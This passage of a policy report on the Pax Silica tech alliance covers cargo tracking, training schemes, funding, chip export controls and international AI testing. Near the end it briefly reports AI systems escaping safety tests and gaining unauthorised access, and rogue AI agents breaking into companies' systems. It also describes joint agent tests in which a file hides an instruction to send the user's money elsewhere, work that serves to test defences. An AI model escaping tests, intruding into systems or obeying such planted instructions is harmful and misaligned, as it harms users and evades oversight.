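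Its list of 21 eligible countries and economies does not match Pax Silica's membership. It includes Indonesia, which has not signed, and omits Germany and the Netherlands, which have, even though Helberg had singled out the port of Rotterdam. If the project went ahead with this list, faster clearance would be another benefit that does not depend on signing.

### Who would control the cargo data?

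The State Department wants one system that draws on the software customs agencies, ports and shippers already use. Each would therefore still hold its own records, but the American organisation that builds the platform would handle the combined data, at least at first. The department would approve every foreign participant and subcontractor and review each stage of the work before the next begins. It would also keep rights to use the intellectual property created under the project.

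The federal regulation behind those rights also lets the US government obtain and use data produced under an award. It is unclear whether that covers a Panamanian importer's customs filings. Bureaucracy Times lists access to data among the unanswered questions, along with the AI's accuracy and how a company could correct a mistake. It also notes that the proposal gives the AI no legal authority over cargo. Customs officers would still decide under national law, though a busy officer may not often overrule the AI's score.

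One applicant asked what would happen if the builder were a logistics company and its own or its competitors' shipments went through the system. The department replied that applicants must disclose such interests and that it would set any safeguards in the terms of the award. A Panamanian shipper will have to wait for those terms to learn what safeguards, if any, will apply.

The State Department presents the system as an alternative to a competitor's "insecure" national logistics platform, which it says could be used for economic coercion. It almost certainly means LOGINK, a cargo-data platform backed by the Chinese government. But a member that moved its trade onto an American platform would also depend on whoever ran it. Losing trusted status could slow a company's exports even if no government banned them. This would raise L in the joining condition, the harm to a member if it later lost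 access.

### A second use in enforcing export controls

Bean notes that real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips. Suppose an American company has a licence to send 1,000 AI servers to a data centre in Singapore. The tracking log would show whether all 1,000 reached the port and whether the buyer on the customs form was the one named in the licence. Investigators can already check this by requesting records from several companies and countries, but that can take months, and by then the chips may be somewhere else.

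Smugglers can avoid a voluntary system by not joining it. The system could still help catch them, because inspectors could spend less time on trusted shippers and more on everyone else. A harder problem is that a buyer can resell chips after delivery or let a Chinese company use them over the internet. The notice mentions tracking through to "end-use deployment", but the signed log it describes stops at the destination port. Without checks inside data centres, the system would show that the chips had arrived but not who was using them.

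A government that accepts the offer to get faster trade may also be helping Washington monitor its own companies' trade. This monitoring may suit Japan, which has chip technology of its own to protect, better than a trading hub that earns money from shipping goods to everyone.

### Training engineers and sending volunteers

At the June summit, Helberg also announced the Foundry School, a manufacturing course run with Stanford University for engineers and entrepreneurs "across the Pax Silica economies". By the time Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched it on 3 September, it had become mainly an American programme. Georgia Tech (2026), one of the universities involved, describes it as part of an effort to strengthen American manufacturing, a sector that the State Department estimates will need to fill 3.8 million jobs by 2033.

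The course has 17 sessions, according to *Foundry School to Address Skilled Worker Gap in US Manufacturing* (Jamison, 2026). The first stage began in September at seven American universities and covers factory design, supply chains and running a plant. Ten sessions at Stanford follow from January 2027 on subjects such as automation and precision tooling, and the last covers why past manufacturing ventures failed. The founder or chief executive of a manufacturing company leads each session. Some instructors come from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and India, but for now the course is for Americans, and the State Department is still working with Congress to bring in students from partner economies.

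Bean wants the school expanded to meet demand in developing countries, where China also offers training places. Helberg's original plan included a curriculum that institutions in other Pax Silica economies could adopt, which would reach more people than bringing them to California.

The US Tech Corps, now called the Tech Prosperity Corps, is aimed at developing countries. The Peace Corps, the US agency that sends volunteers abroad, launched it on 20 February during the AI summit in New Delhi (Peace Corps, 2026). *US Plans Peace Corps Revamp to Gain Edge in AI Over China* (Lowenkron and Eastland, 2026) describes a plan to send up to 5,000 science and mathematics graduates, starting with 500. Most would spend 12 to 27 months abroad, including three months of training, and receive housing and a living stipend. Experienced professionals could instead volunteer online for 5 to 15 hours a week.

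A country qualifies if it hosts the Peace Corps, buys AI through the American AI Exports Program and asks for help. It does not have to belong to Pax Silica. The Peace Corps' *American Technology to Power Prosperity* gives the example of a country that buys an AI system for its hospitals, including a tool that turns recordings of patient visits into clinical notes. Volunteers would adapt the system to the local language and one hospital's routine, train the staff and help write privacy rules. A poor country's health ministry could find this more useful than a discount, because software often goes unused when nobody on site can make it work.

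MIT FutureTech's *The Peace Corps is recruiting volunteers to sell AI to developing nations* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who expects the recruits to act as "on-the-ground promoters" of American technology. The Peace Corps' own plans support her view, since volunteers may help a government decide where buying AI would do the most good, with mentors from companies that sell it, and may later work for those companies. Volunteers could still help a hospital a lot, but a ministry should not treat them as neutral advisers on what to buy.

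Placements also have to wait for the first sales. The Peace Corps had hoped to have volunteers working by autumn 2026, but Commerce did not name its first export consortia until 16 November, so that timing now looks very unlikely.

### How much money is there?

| Incentive | Announced | Appropriated | Awarded | Spent or delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | Amount not established | Amount not established | Amount not established |
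| Pax Pass | Up to $50 million of the Fund | Notice names existing technology funds, but "pending availability" | No confirmed recipient by 17 November | No confirmed start |
| Foundry School | Courses for Pax Silica economies, no known budget | No known sum | Eight American universities are taking part | First US stage opened in September |
| Tech Prosperity Corps | Up to 5,000 volunteers | No known separate sum | Placements depend on export sales | No confirmed deployments |

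Pax Pass has the clearest timetable but may already be late. Applications closed on 20 August and the State Department expected work to start on 30 September, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm an award by 17 November. It cautions that an award may exist without appearing in public records. The official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, which may be a clerical error.

Even if Congress provides all $250 million, the Fund will be small compared with the AI industry's spending. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. At the lower figure, or $50 million per megawatt, the whole Fund would pay for 5 megawatts, which is 0.5% of a data centre the size of Stargate UAE. The Pax Pass money would pay for 1 megawatt.

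The Fund is also small compared with the cost of a chip factory. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The Fund would cover about 1.1% of one. *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) describes an award of up to $375 million to one American chipmaker for a single research project, which is 1.5 times the size of the Fund. Divided equally among the 24 signatories other than the United States, the Fund would come to about $10 million each.

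These comparisons are fair because the State Department lists mines, processing plants and factories among the Fund's purposes. A few million dollars can matter for software, surveys and site preparation, but the Fund needs money from other sources for these larger projects.

### Can public money draw in private capital?

Bean, who supports Pax Silica, finds few tangible results so far apart from the Foundry School and Pax Pass, though he considers the planned industrial hub in the Philippines promising. He thinks the alliance will lose relevance unless partners see clear benefits. He hoped for investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals, construction starts or specific sums in the federal budget by the alliance's first anniversary, which is next week.

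Helberg and Lewin reply that critics should look at private capital rather than government spending. Lewin argues that even one or two billion dollars of government spending is tiny beside American capital markets, and that the United States cannot beat a centrally planned economy with aid. Helberg contrasts his approach with the CHIPS Act, under which the government paid companies directly to build factories. He wants each initiative to be a product that companies will use and pay for, so that it survives after public support ends. The Pax Pass notice likewise requires money from outside the US government to sustain the system after the US-funded pilot, so Panama or its shippers may end up paying for it.

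Afsaneh Beschloss, the investment manager who chaired the discussion, raised the hardest problem for this plan. Private money flows to the United States because returns there have been far higher than those on emerging-market shares. Lewin replied that developing countries need to reduce corruption, regulation and capital controls to attract investors. That may be good advice, but those reforms take years, and a grant of a few million dollars can make up for only a small difference in returns.

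Lewin also said that Washington had cut aid by a few billion dollars and that Helberg had already mobilised several times that amount in private capital, but Lewin did not name the projects. SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala were investing in technology long before Pax Silica, so their presence in the consortium does not show that the Fund changed where they invest. Better evidence would be a mine or factory that private investors had turned down and then financed once the Fund paid for part of it.

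## What members are asked to do on exports, investment and suppliers

The United States asks its partners to match its restrictions on exports to China, screen foreign investment in sensitive companies, and keep suppliers it distrusts out of their networks and data centres. Neither Pax Silica declaration is binding, so any legal obligation comes from American export law, members' own laws, or trade agreements.

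| Request | Where it has legal force | What a refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Match American export controls | Members' export laws; American rules on foreign-made goods | Washington controls the foreign goods itself and punishes companies that sell them |
| Screen foreign investment | Members' screening laws | The country's investors miss easier treatment in the United States |
| Exclude untrusted suppliers | Members' telecoms laws; American procurement and export law | Companies lose American contracts or technology; governments face political pressure |

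### How American law reaches foreign goods

A machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands is a Dutch export but may also fall under American law. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims control over goods that companies make abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. It can fine companies that ignore the rule or cut them off from American parts, which few toolmakers could do without.

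Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how BIS extended this reach to more foreign-made items in December 2024 and added controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. BIS exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which already had comparable controls, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan. Partners could therefore write their own restrictions and decide on licences themselves, or leave those decisions to the US government.

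### How Japan and the Netherlands came to restrict chipmaking tools

On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The American equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost Chinese orders, while Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML could go on selling. If foreign companies had filled the gap, the American companies would have lost revenue with little effect on China.

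After months of talks, American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, but never published it. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced controls under existing laws, without naming China in their rules. Japan's trade ministry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment, for steps such as cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography, to its control list under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Since July 2023 exporters have needed individual licences to send them to China, with a simpler procedure for 42 other destinations. The Dutch government used a provision of EU law that lets a member state control extra goods for reasons of public security. From September 2023 it required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and for some deposition tools.

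The Dutch restrictions kept growing. Around the end of 2023, the government partly revoked a licence that ASML already held. The United States had claimed control over shipments of two older ASML models to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. It extended the licensing to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The government had objected to American demands and then largely met them, which is why Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, describes its present resistance as a sharp turn.

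### What the controls cost, and what they did to China

ASML expected the restrictions to affect 10–15% of its Chinese sales in 2024. But its total sales to China rose, because Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines and bought many older models that needed no licence. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Tokyo Electron earned 47% of its revenue in China in the first quarter of 2024. So far, the restrictions have hurt both companies mainly by preventing sales they might otherwise have made and by giving Chinese customers a strong reason to replace them.

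The US House of Representatives' select committee on China found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that Chinese companies spent $38 billion on chipmaking tools from the five largest suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the suppliers' combined sales. Most of these purchases were legal, which shows that the rules left a lot of useful equipment uncontrolled. The purchases are weaker evidence that Japan or the Netherlands failed to enforce what they had promised.

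The effect on China's chips is hard to isolate. China's best chips are still at 7 nm, more because of the 2019 EUV ban than because of the 2023 controls. SMIC was making a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone in August 2023, before the Dutch rules took effect, using machines it had bought earlier. Restricting DUV machines mainly limits how many such chips China can produce. It probably also sped up development of the Chinese DUV machines that went into production this year, though Beijing was subsidising its toolmakers long before 2022.

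### The MATCH Act

In June, Dutch officials lobbied against the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. According to Stan, the bill would give allies with large chip industries 150 days to align their controls on China with Washington's. If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment makers. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, notes that the bill also covers servicing. This could matter as much as new sales, because machines already in Chinese factories need spare parts and maintenance.

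The MATCH Act is now close to becoming law. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, names the MATCH Act as one of the three. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the chip measures five days earlier.

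Sjoerdsma has told the Dutch parliament that if the act passes, his government will ask the US administration not to enforce it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise", according to China's Global Times (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua (2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Germany has a stake in the dispute because Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML.

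For the Netherlands, the cost of alignment (C in the joining condition) may therefore rise a great deal only months after it joined Pax Silica. Its earlier controls have also given it less security than it might have hoped. They earned it an exemption in 2024, but under the MATCH Act the Netherlands would have to meet a new American standard to keep deciding for itself.

### Screening foreign investment

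The United States asks partners to check whether foreign buyers of their companies could gain access to sensitive technology. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews such purchases and can recommend that the president block them. Under American law, investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can qualify for exemptions from parts of this review, partly because their governments screen investment well and cooperate with the United States. Countries have no obligation to the United States to screen investment, but investors from countries that do no screening do not get these exemptions.

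In the EU, each national government decides whether to block a foreign purchase. EU law did not originally require members to screen these purchases, and negotiators agreed on a revision to make screening compulsory only in December 2025. The United States also restricts its own citizens' and companies' investments in Chinese chips and AI. The European Commission has only recommended that member states review such investments.

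Nexperia's case shows how investment and export rules can combine. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, and its Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. According to Dutch court documents, American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June 2025 that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would almost certainly have to leave if the company wanted an exemption from a planned extension of the blacklist to subsidiaries. Washington issued that extension on 29 September. The next day the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions under a 1952 emergency law, citing mismanagement and denying that it had acted under American pressure.

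China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers warned of stoppages. In November the United States suspended its subsidiary rule as part of a truce with Beijing, and nine days later the Dutch government suspended its own order. The Dutch may have had good reasons of their own to intervene, but much of the harm from Chinese retaliation fell on their companies and customers, and the Dutch had no part in the truce.

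### Keeping out untrusted suppliers

The founding declaration's goal of "only trusted networks" is legally binding only where a member has written a similar rule into its own law. The United Kingdom requires telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and other European countries have set their own restrictions and deadlines. American procurement law adds pressure on companies, including foreign ones, because the US government may not contract with a business that relies on Huawei equipment in its important systems.

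American export law also discourages other countries from using Chinese AI chips. In May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with Ascend chips, then quickly withdrew the statement. No treaty obliged Malaysia to avoid Huawei, but a government that wants Nvidia's chips has reason to be careful. The Abu Dhabi company G42 had already dropped Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

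### The trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia

President Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, six weeks before the first Pax Silica signatures. Their economic-security clauses use the word that the declaration avoids, "shall". The Malaysian agreement contains four main commitments of this kind:

- When the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons, Malaysia is to adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one, where the two share the concern.
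- Malaysia is to align with American unilateral export controls and make sure that its companies do not fill the gaps they create.
- It is to explore a way of screening incoming investment for security risks and cooperate with Washington on the subject.
- If it signs a trade agreement with another country that threatens essential American interests, the United States may end the deal and restore its earlier tariff after consultations.

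Cambodia accepted similar terms, and in return both countries got a general tariff of 19%, with exemptions for some products. The clause on export controls is much more demanding than anything in Pax Silica, because it refers to controls that Washington writes alone and can change later. Malaysian ministers have answered critics by stressing the words about shared concerns, which would let Malaysia argue that it does not share a particular concern. That argument works better for import restrictions than for the separate clause on export controls.

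Neither agreement could take effect until the governments had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other in writing. It is unclear whether they have done so, so the clauses may not yet bind Malaysia or Cambodia. The tariff threat behind the agreements has also weakened, because the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law used for the earlier tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Washington can use other tariff laws, but these require investigations or limit the size or duration of the duties.

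Neither country is in Pax Silica. The strictest written obligations therefore apply to two states that export heavily to the United States and signed under the threat of tariffs, while closer US technology partners have made only political promises.

### The chip restrictions of November 2026

The licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil was one part of a rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026. The other part concerns Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips but use the internet to rent ones in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

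The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold, and fewer of the newer chips. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading customers across several sites. Operators already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

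The rule came out as Trump left for Asia and took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) links the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that officials there had ignored smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry condemning the rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

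At the summit, Xi and Trump stressed their friendship. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump seemed to distinguish between limiting sales of the most advanced chips and continuing to sell less advanced ones. The two leaders are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

There is no sign yet that partners have followed with their own rules on remote access. Singapore, the member most directly affected, said it was studying the details. Its government defended the country's reputation as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said talks with American officials were under way (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export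 rules*). Singapore has something to lose from agreeing too readily. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could end South-east Asia's data-centre boom.

The rule does not depend on partners' agreement. BIS can withhold the chips, and it threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. But it cannot easily find out who is using a server in Johor, for example, without local help.

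### What smuggling shows about enforcement

CNAS estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists of scattered cases, resellers' offers and press reports. The middle estimate is four times the number of chips that the US Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025.

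A smuggler needs only one country that doesn't check buyers. If nine members examine every buyer and a tenth does not, a front company in the tenth can order servers, declare itself the final user and send them on. The other nine members' checks then make little difference, and tightening them may move more orders to the tenth.

Even a well-run state can have gaps in its enforcement of export controls, as a case in Singapore shows. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in transactions worth about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and officials could not say at first whether they had stayed there. The charge was fraud because Singapore does not generally enforce another country's unilateral export controls. A resale that broke only American law, with no deception of the supplier, would have been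 harder to prosecute. Malaysia closed part of its own gap in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips, though officials still depend heavily on traders to declare what they are shipping.

The largest current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators began examining it in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Singapore is also investigating. Chips lose much of their value during a two-year investigation, before a court could order anyone to return them.

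Lax members are only part of the explanation, because until this November exporters could make most sales to Singapore or Malaysia without an American official checking the buyer first. The Chip Security Act, also in the defence bill, is meant to help by having chips report their location, but that would not reveal who uses them remotely.

### Who decides policy towards China?

The American case for common controls is strongest for chipmaking equipment, because so few companies make it. The gap between the American controls of October 2022 and the later Japanese and Dutch rules gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. American companies can fairly complain when their government forbids a sale that a Japanese or Dutch competitor is still allowed to make.

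Allies object to having the terms set for them. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after the ministers' meeting. He added that European controls are effective and that there is no leakage. But the American complaint is mainly about machines that Europeans may legally sell, so better enforcement in Europe would not settle the disagreement over how much to forbid.

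The allies' better argument is that Washington's own policy is inconsistent. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington still permits H200 sales case by case, while Congress is trying to stop ASML from selling older machines. A Dutch minister who accepts a loss for security has to explain at home why an American company may sell China a chip that Chinese factories cannot match.

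American officials could reply that selling finished chips keeps Chinese developers dependent, while selling tools helps China end its dependence. That policy is coherent, but the allies did not help choose it, and Washington has changed it several times in two years. If Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act, it would remove some of the inconsistency by barring sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

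The experience of 2023 suggests that negotiation can produce real restrictions within about a year, though with gaps that American officials dislike. The MATCH Act would be faster and could close some of those gaps. But it would also give Japan and the Netherlands a reason to reduce the American content in their machines, which over time would weaken the legal basis for controlling them. A promise to consult allies before loosening controls on American chips would have few drawbacks for Washington by comparison, but Pax Silica's founding declaration does not contain one.

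## Rules for AI systems inside the alliances

The obligations described so far concern chips, factory equipment, investors and suppliers. They affect who can obtain AI technology but barely address how developers should test a model or what should happen when one behaves dangerously. Pax Silica's main text on AI policy is a separate statement of about 350 words, which 35 countries signed around the June 2026 summit.

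### The AI Opportunity statement

In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories set out three priorities:

- They support policies that advance innovation and investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment".
- They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting "our AI stack" together to partner countries.
- They want more venture capital to cross borders, more data centres, wider access to compute, and more work on both open and closed models.

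The text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It mentions testing once, as something start-ups and other builders should be free to do with their own products. Governments take on no duty to evaluate models before release, report incidents or warn each other about dangerous behaviour. They want AI to be "secure and trusted" but define neither word.

MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories never reject strict rules, but the summary fits what American officials have said. Helberg told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report (2026). He objects to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" because he thinks it leads countries to duplicate each other's investments. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*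 (2026) quotes him as wanting people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology". In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Kratsios's speech in New Delhi.

### How European signatories can square it with the AI Act

All Pax Silica members signed the statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If so, the signatories include Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden, where the EU AI Act applies directly. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A national government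 cannot suspend these duties by signing a political statement.

A European minister could argue that the AI Act is itself pro-growth, since companies face one law instead of 27 and customers have more reason to trust what they buy. The statement is vague enough to allow this argument. The statement could still matter when the EU revises its rules, because US officials could remind governments of what they signed. But a lighter AI Act would be weak evidence of American influence, since the Commission had already proposed delaying some of the Act's requirements in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed.

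Several signatories have since asked for stricter rules, which suggests they do not feel bound to oppose them. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The group included the leaders of Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore, all Pax Silica members. It cited recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. It also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

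Euronews reports that European governments were also wary of the San Francisco Declaration because they worried about their regulatory autonomy and objected to the term "superintelligence". The AI Act defines an "AI system", so a joint text that used "superintelligence" instead would probably leave them unsure which systems it covered. The declaration also does little for safety in the sense of the September call. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories want to protect technologies whose theft or transfer could help hostile actors. This would keep a model from those actors but would not improve how it behaves for legitimate users.

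### How standards spread without a treaty

A lead state can influence how others build and test AI without asking them to sign an agreement, for example by setting requirements for what its own government buys. US agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must choose products that have passed tests against FIPS 140, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Foreign suppliers meet the standard to sell to the US government, and their other customers often get the same product because making one version is cheaper than making two. AI tests could spread in the same way if US agencies required them for the models they buy. The EU can have a similar influence because few large developers want to give up its market.

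Export packages can affect AI systems more directly. Each full-stack package in the American AI Exports Program must include security for its models and systems. A health ministry that buys one also gets its suppliers' methods for controlling access, recording activity and checking the model, and later suppliers have to work with those methods. The chip deals with Gulf states also have security conditions, but a data centre could meet them all while its customers trained a model that nobody had evaluated.

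Shared testing methods are the clearest example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that used to be the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to an international network of similar bodies. Governments set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member of the network. All the members except Canada, France and Kenya have signed Pax Silica's founding declaration.

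American ideas about testing reached the network's guidance in under a year:

1. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego to discuss automated tests of AI models.
2. CAISI then published draft guidance on such tests. NIST (2026) noted in February that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including this draft.
3. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, for independent evaluators. NAAIMES (2026) builds on existing guidance, "most notably" a NIST document, AI 800-2.
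4. In November six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris that recognises the network's role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable.

The six governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The governments and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and a public repository of non-sensitive test results. A French evaluator working under that framework could use methods that began in an American draft, although the United States did not sign the declaration.

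NIST said that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Its influence is limited, however, because guidance on measuring a capability does not settle how much of it is too dangerous. Two governments could run the same test of a model's hacking ability, and one could block the model while the other allowed it. American developers can also decline the US government's own hacking tests, which the White House made voluntary in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

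### Who designs and runs the joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. An exercise in February 2025 covered cybersecurity and the safety of models in ten languages, and one in July 2025 covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States took no part in the July exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij and colleagues, 2026), the report on the language tests, does not list the United States as a participant either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no exercise published after July 2025.

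*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tests of agents worked. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes assembled 158 tasks and tested two models in nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless in themselves, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else. Two other AI models judged whether the agent had acted safely, and people who knew the language also judged this for comparison. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the results are a poor guide to which models are safe.

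Singapore ran these tests on its own platform, supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis, while France and South Korea ran variations. The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks and translated and annotated data in Swahili, but no record shows it running a model in any of the exercises.

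Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks or languages and deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. Kenya could add a phishing task that mattered to Kenyans, but the lead institute's tools scored the answers. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model, so a shortage of money cannot fully explain the division of work, and either country may have chosen its role. The public repository promised in Paris would let more researchers check results, but it would not give them the computing power or model access needed to repeat the tests.

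Testing standards come from other countries as well as the United States. Singapore and the United Kingdom had more say over the July 2025 tests than the United States did, because they organised and ran them. That month, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute also became the network's chair, filling the vacancy left by the former head of the US institute (Goo, 2025, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*).

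### What the United States and China have agreed directly

China belongs to neither Pax Silica nor the testing network, so Washington and Beijing have discussed AI risks at their leaders' meetings. Some of the results are firmer than others.

| Subject | Who announced it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI-related incidents | Both governments, 26 September 2026 | A joint commitment to set one up |
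| The name "super intelligence" for AI | The White House, September | A choice of words, with no duties |
| Humans in military decisions | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 20 November | One official's account of a conversation |
| Other military safeguards | Reuters, reporting Bessent's interview | Unspecified |

The incident channel is the firmest, because both governments announced it. If an AI agent in one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use it to ask whether the attack was deliberate before retaliating. But it only helps after something has gone wrong, and it does not limit what companies may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

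The military understanding is harder to assess because Bessent described its scope in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, he spoke on television after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so either version would extend that principle to more weapons. Neither CBS News nor AsiaOne describes any common minimum guardrails for AI models, such as tests before release. Bessent also said that the best defence against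 "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, so he evidently sees no conflict between the understanding and competing with China on AI.

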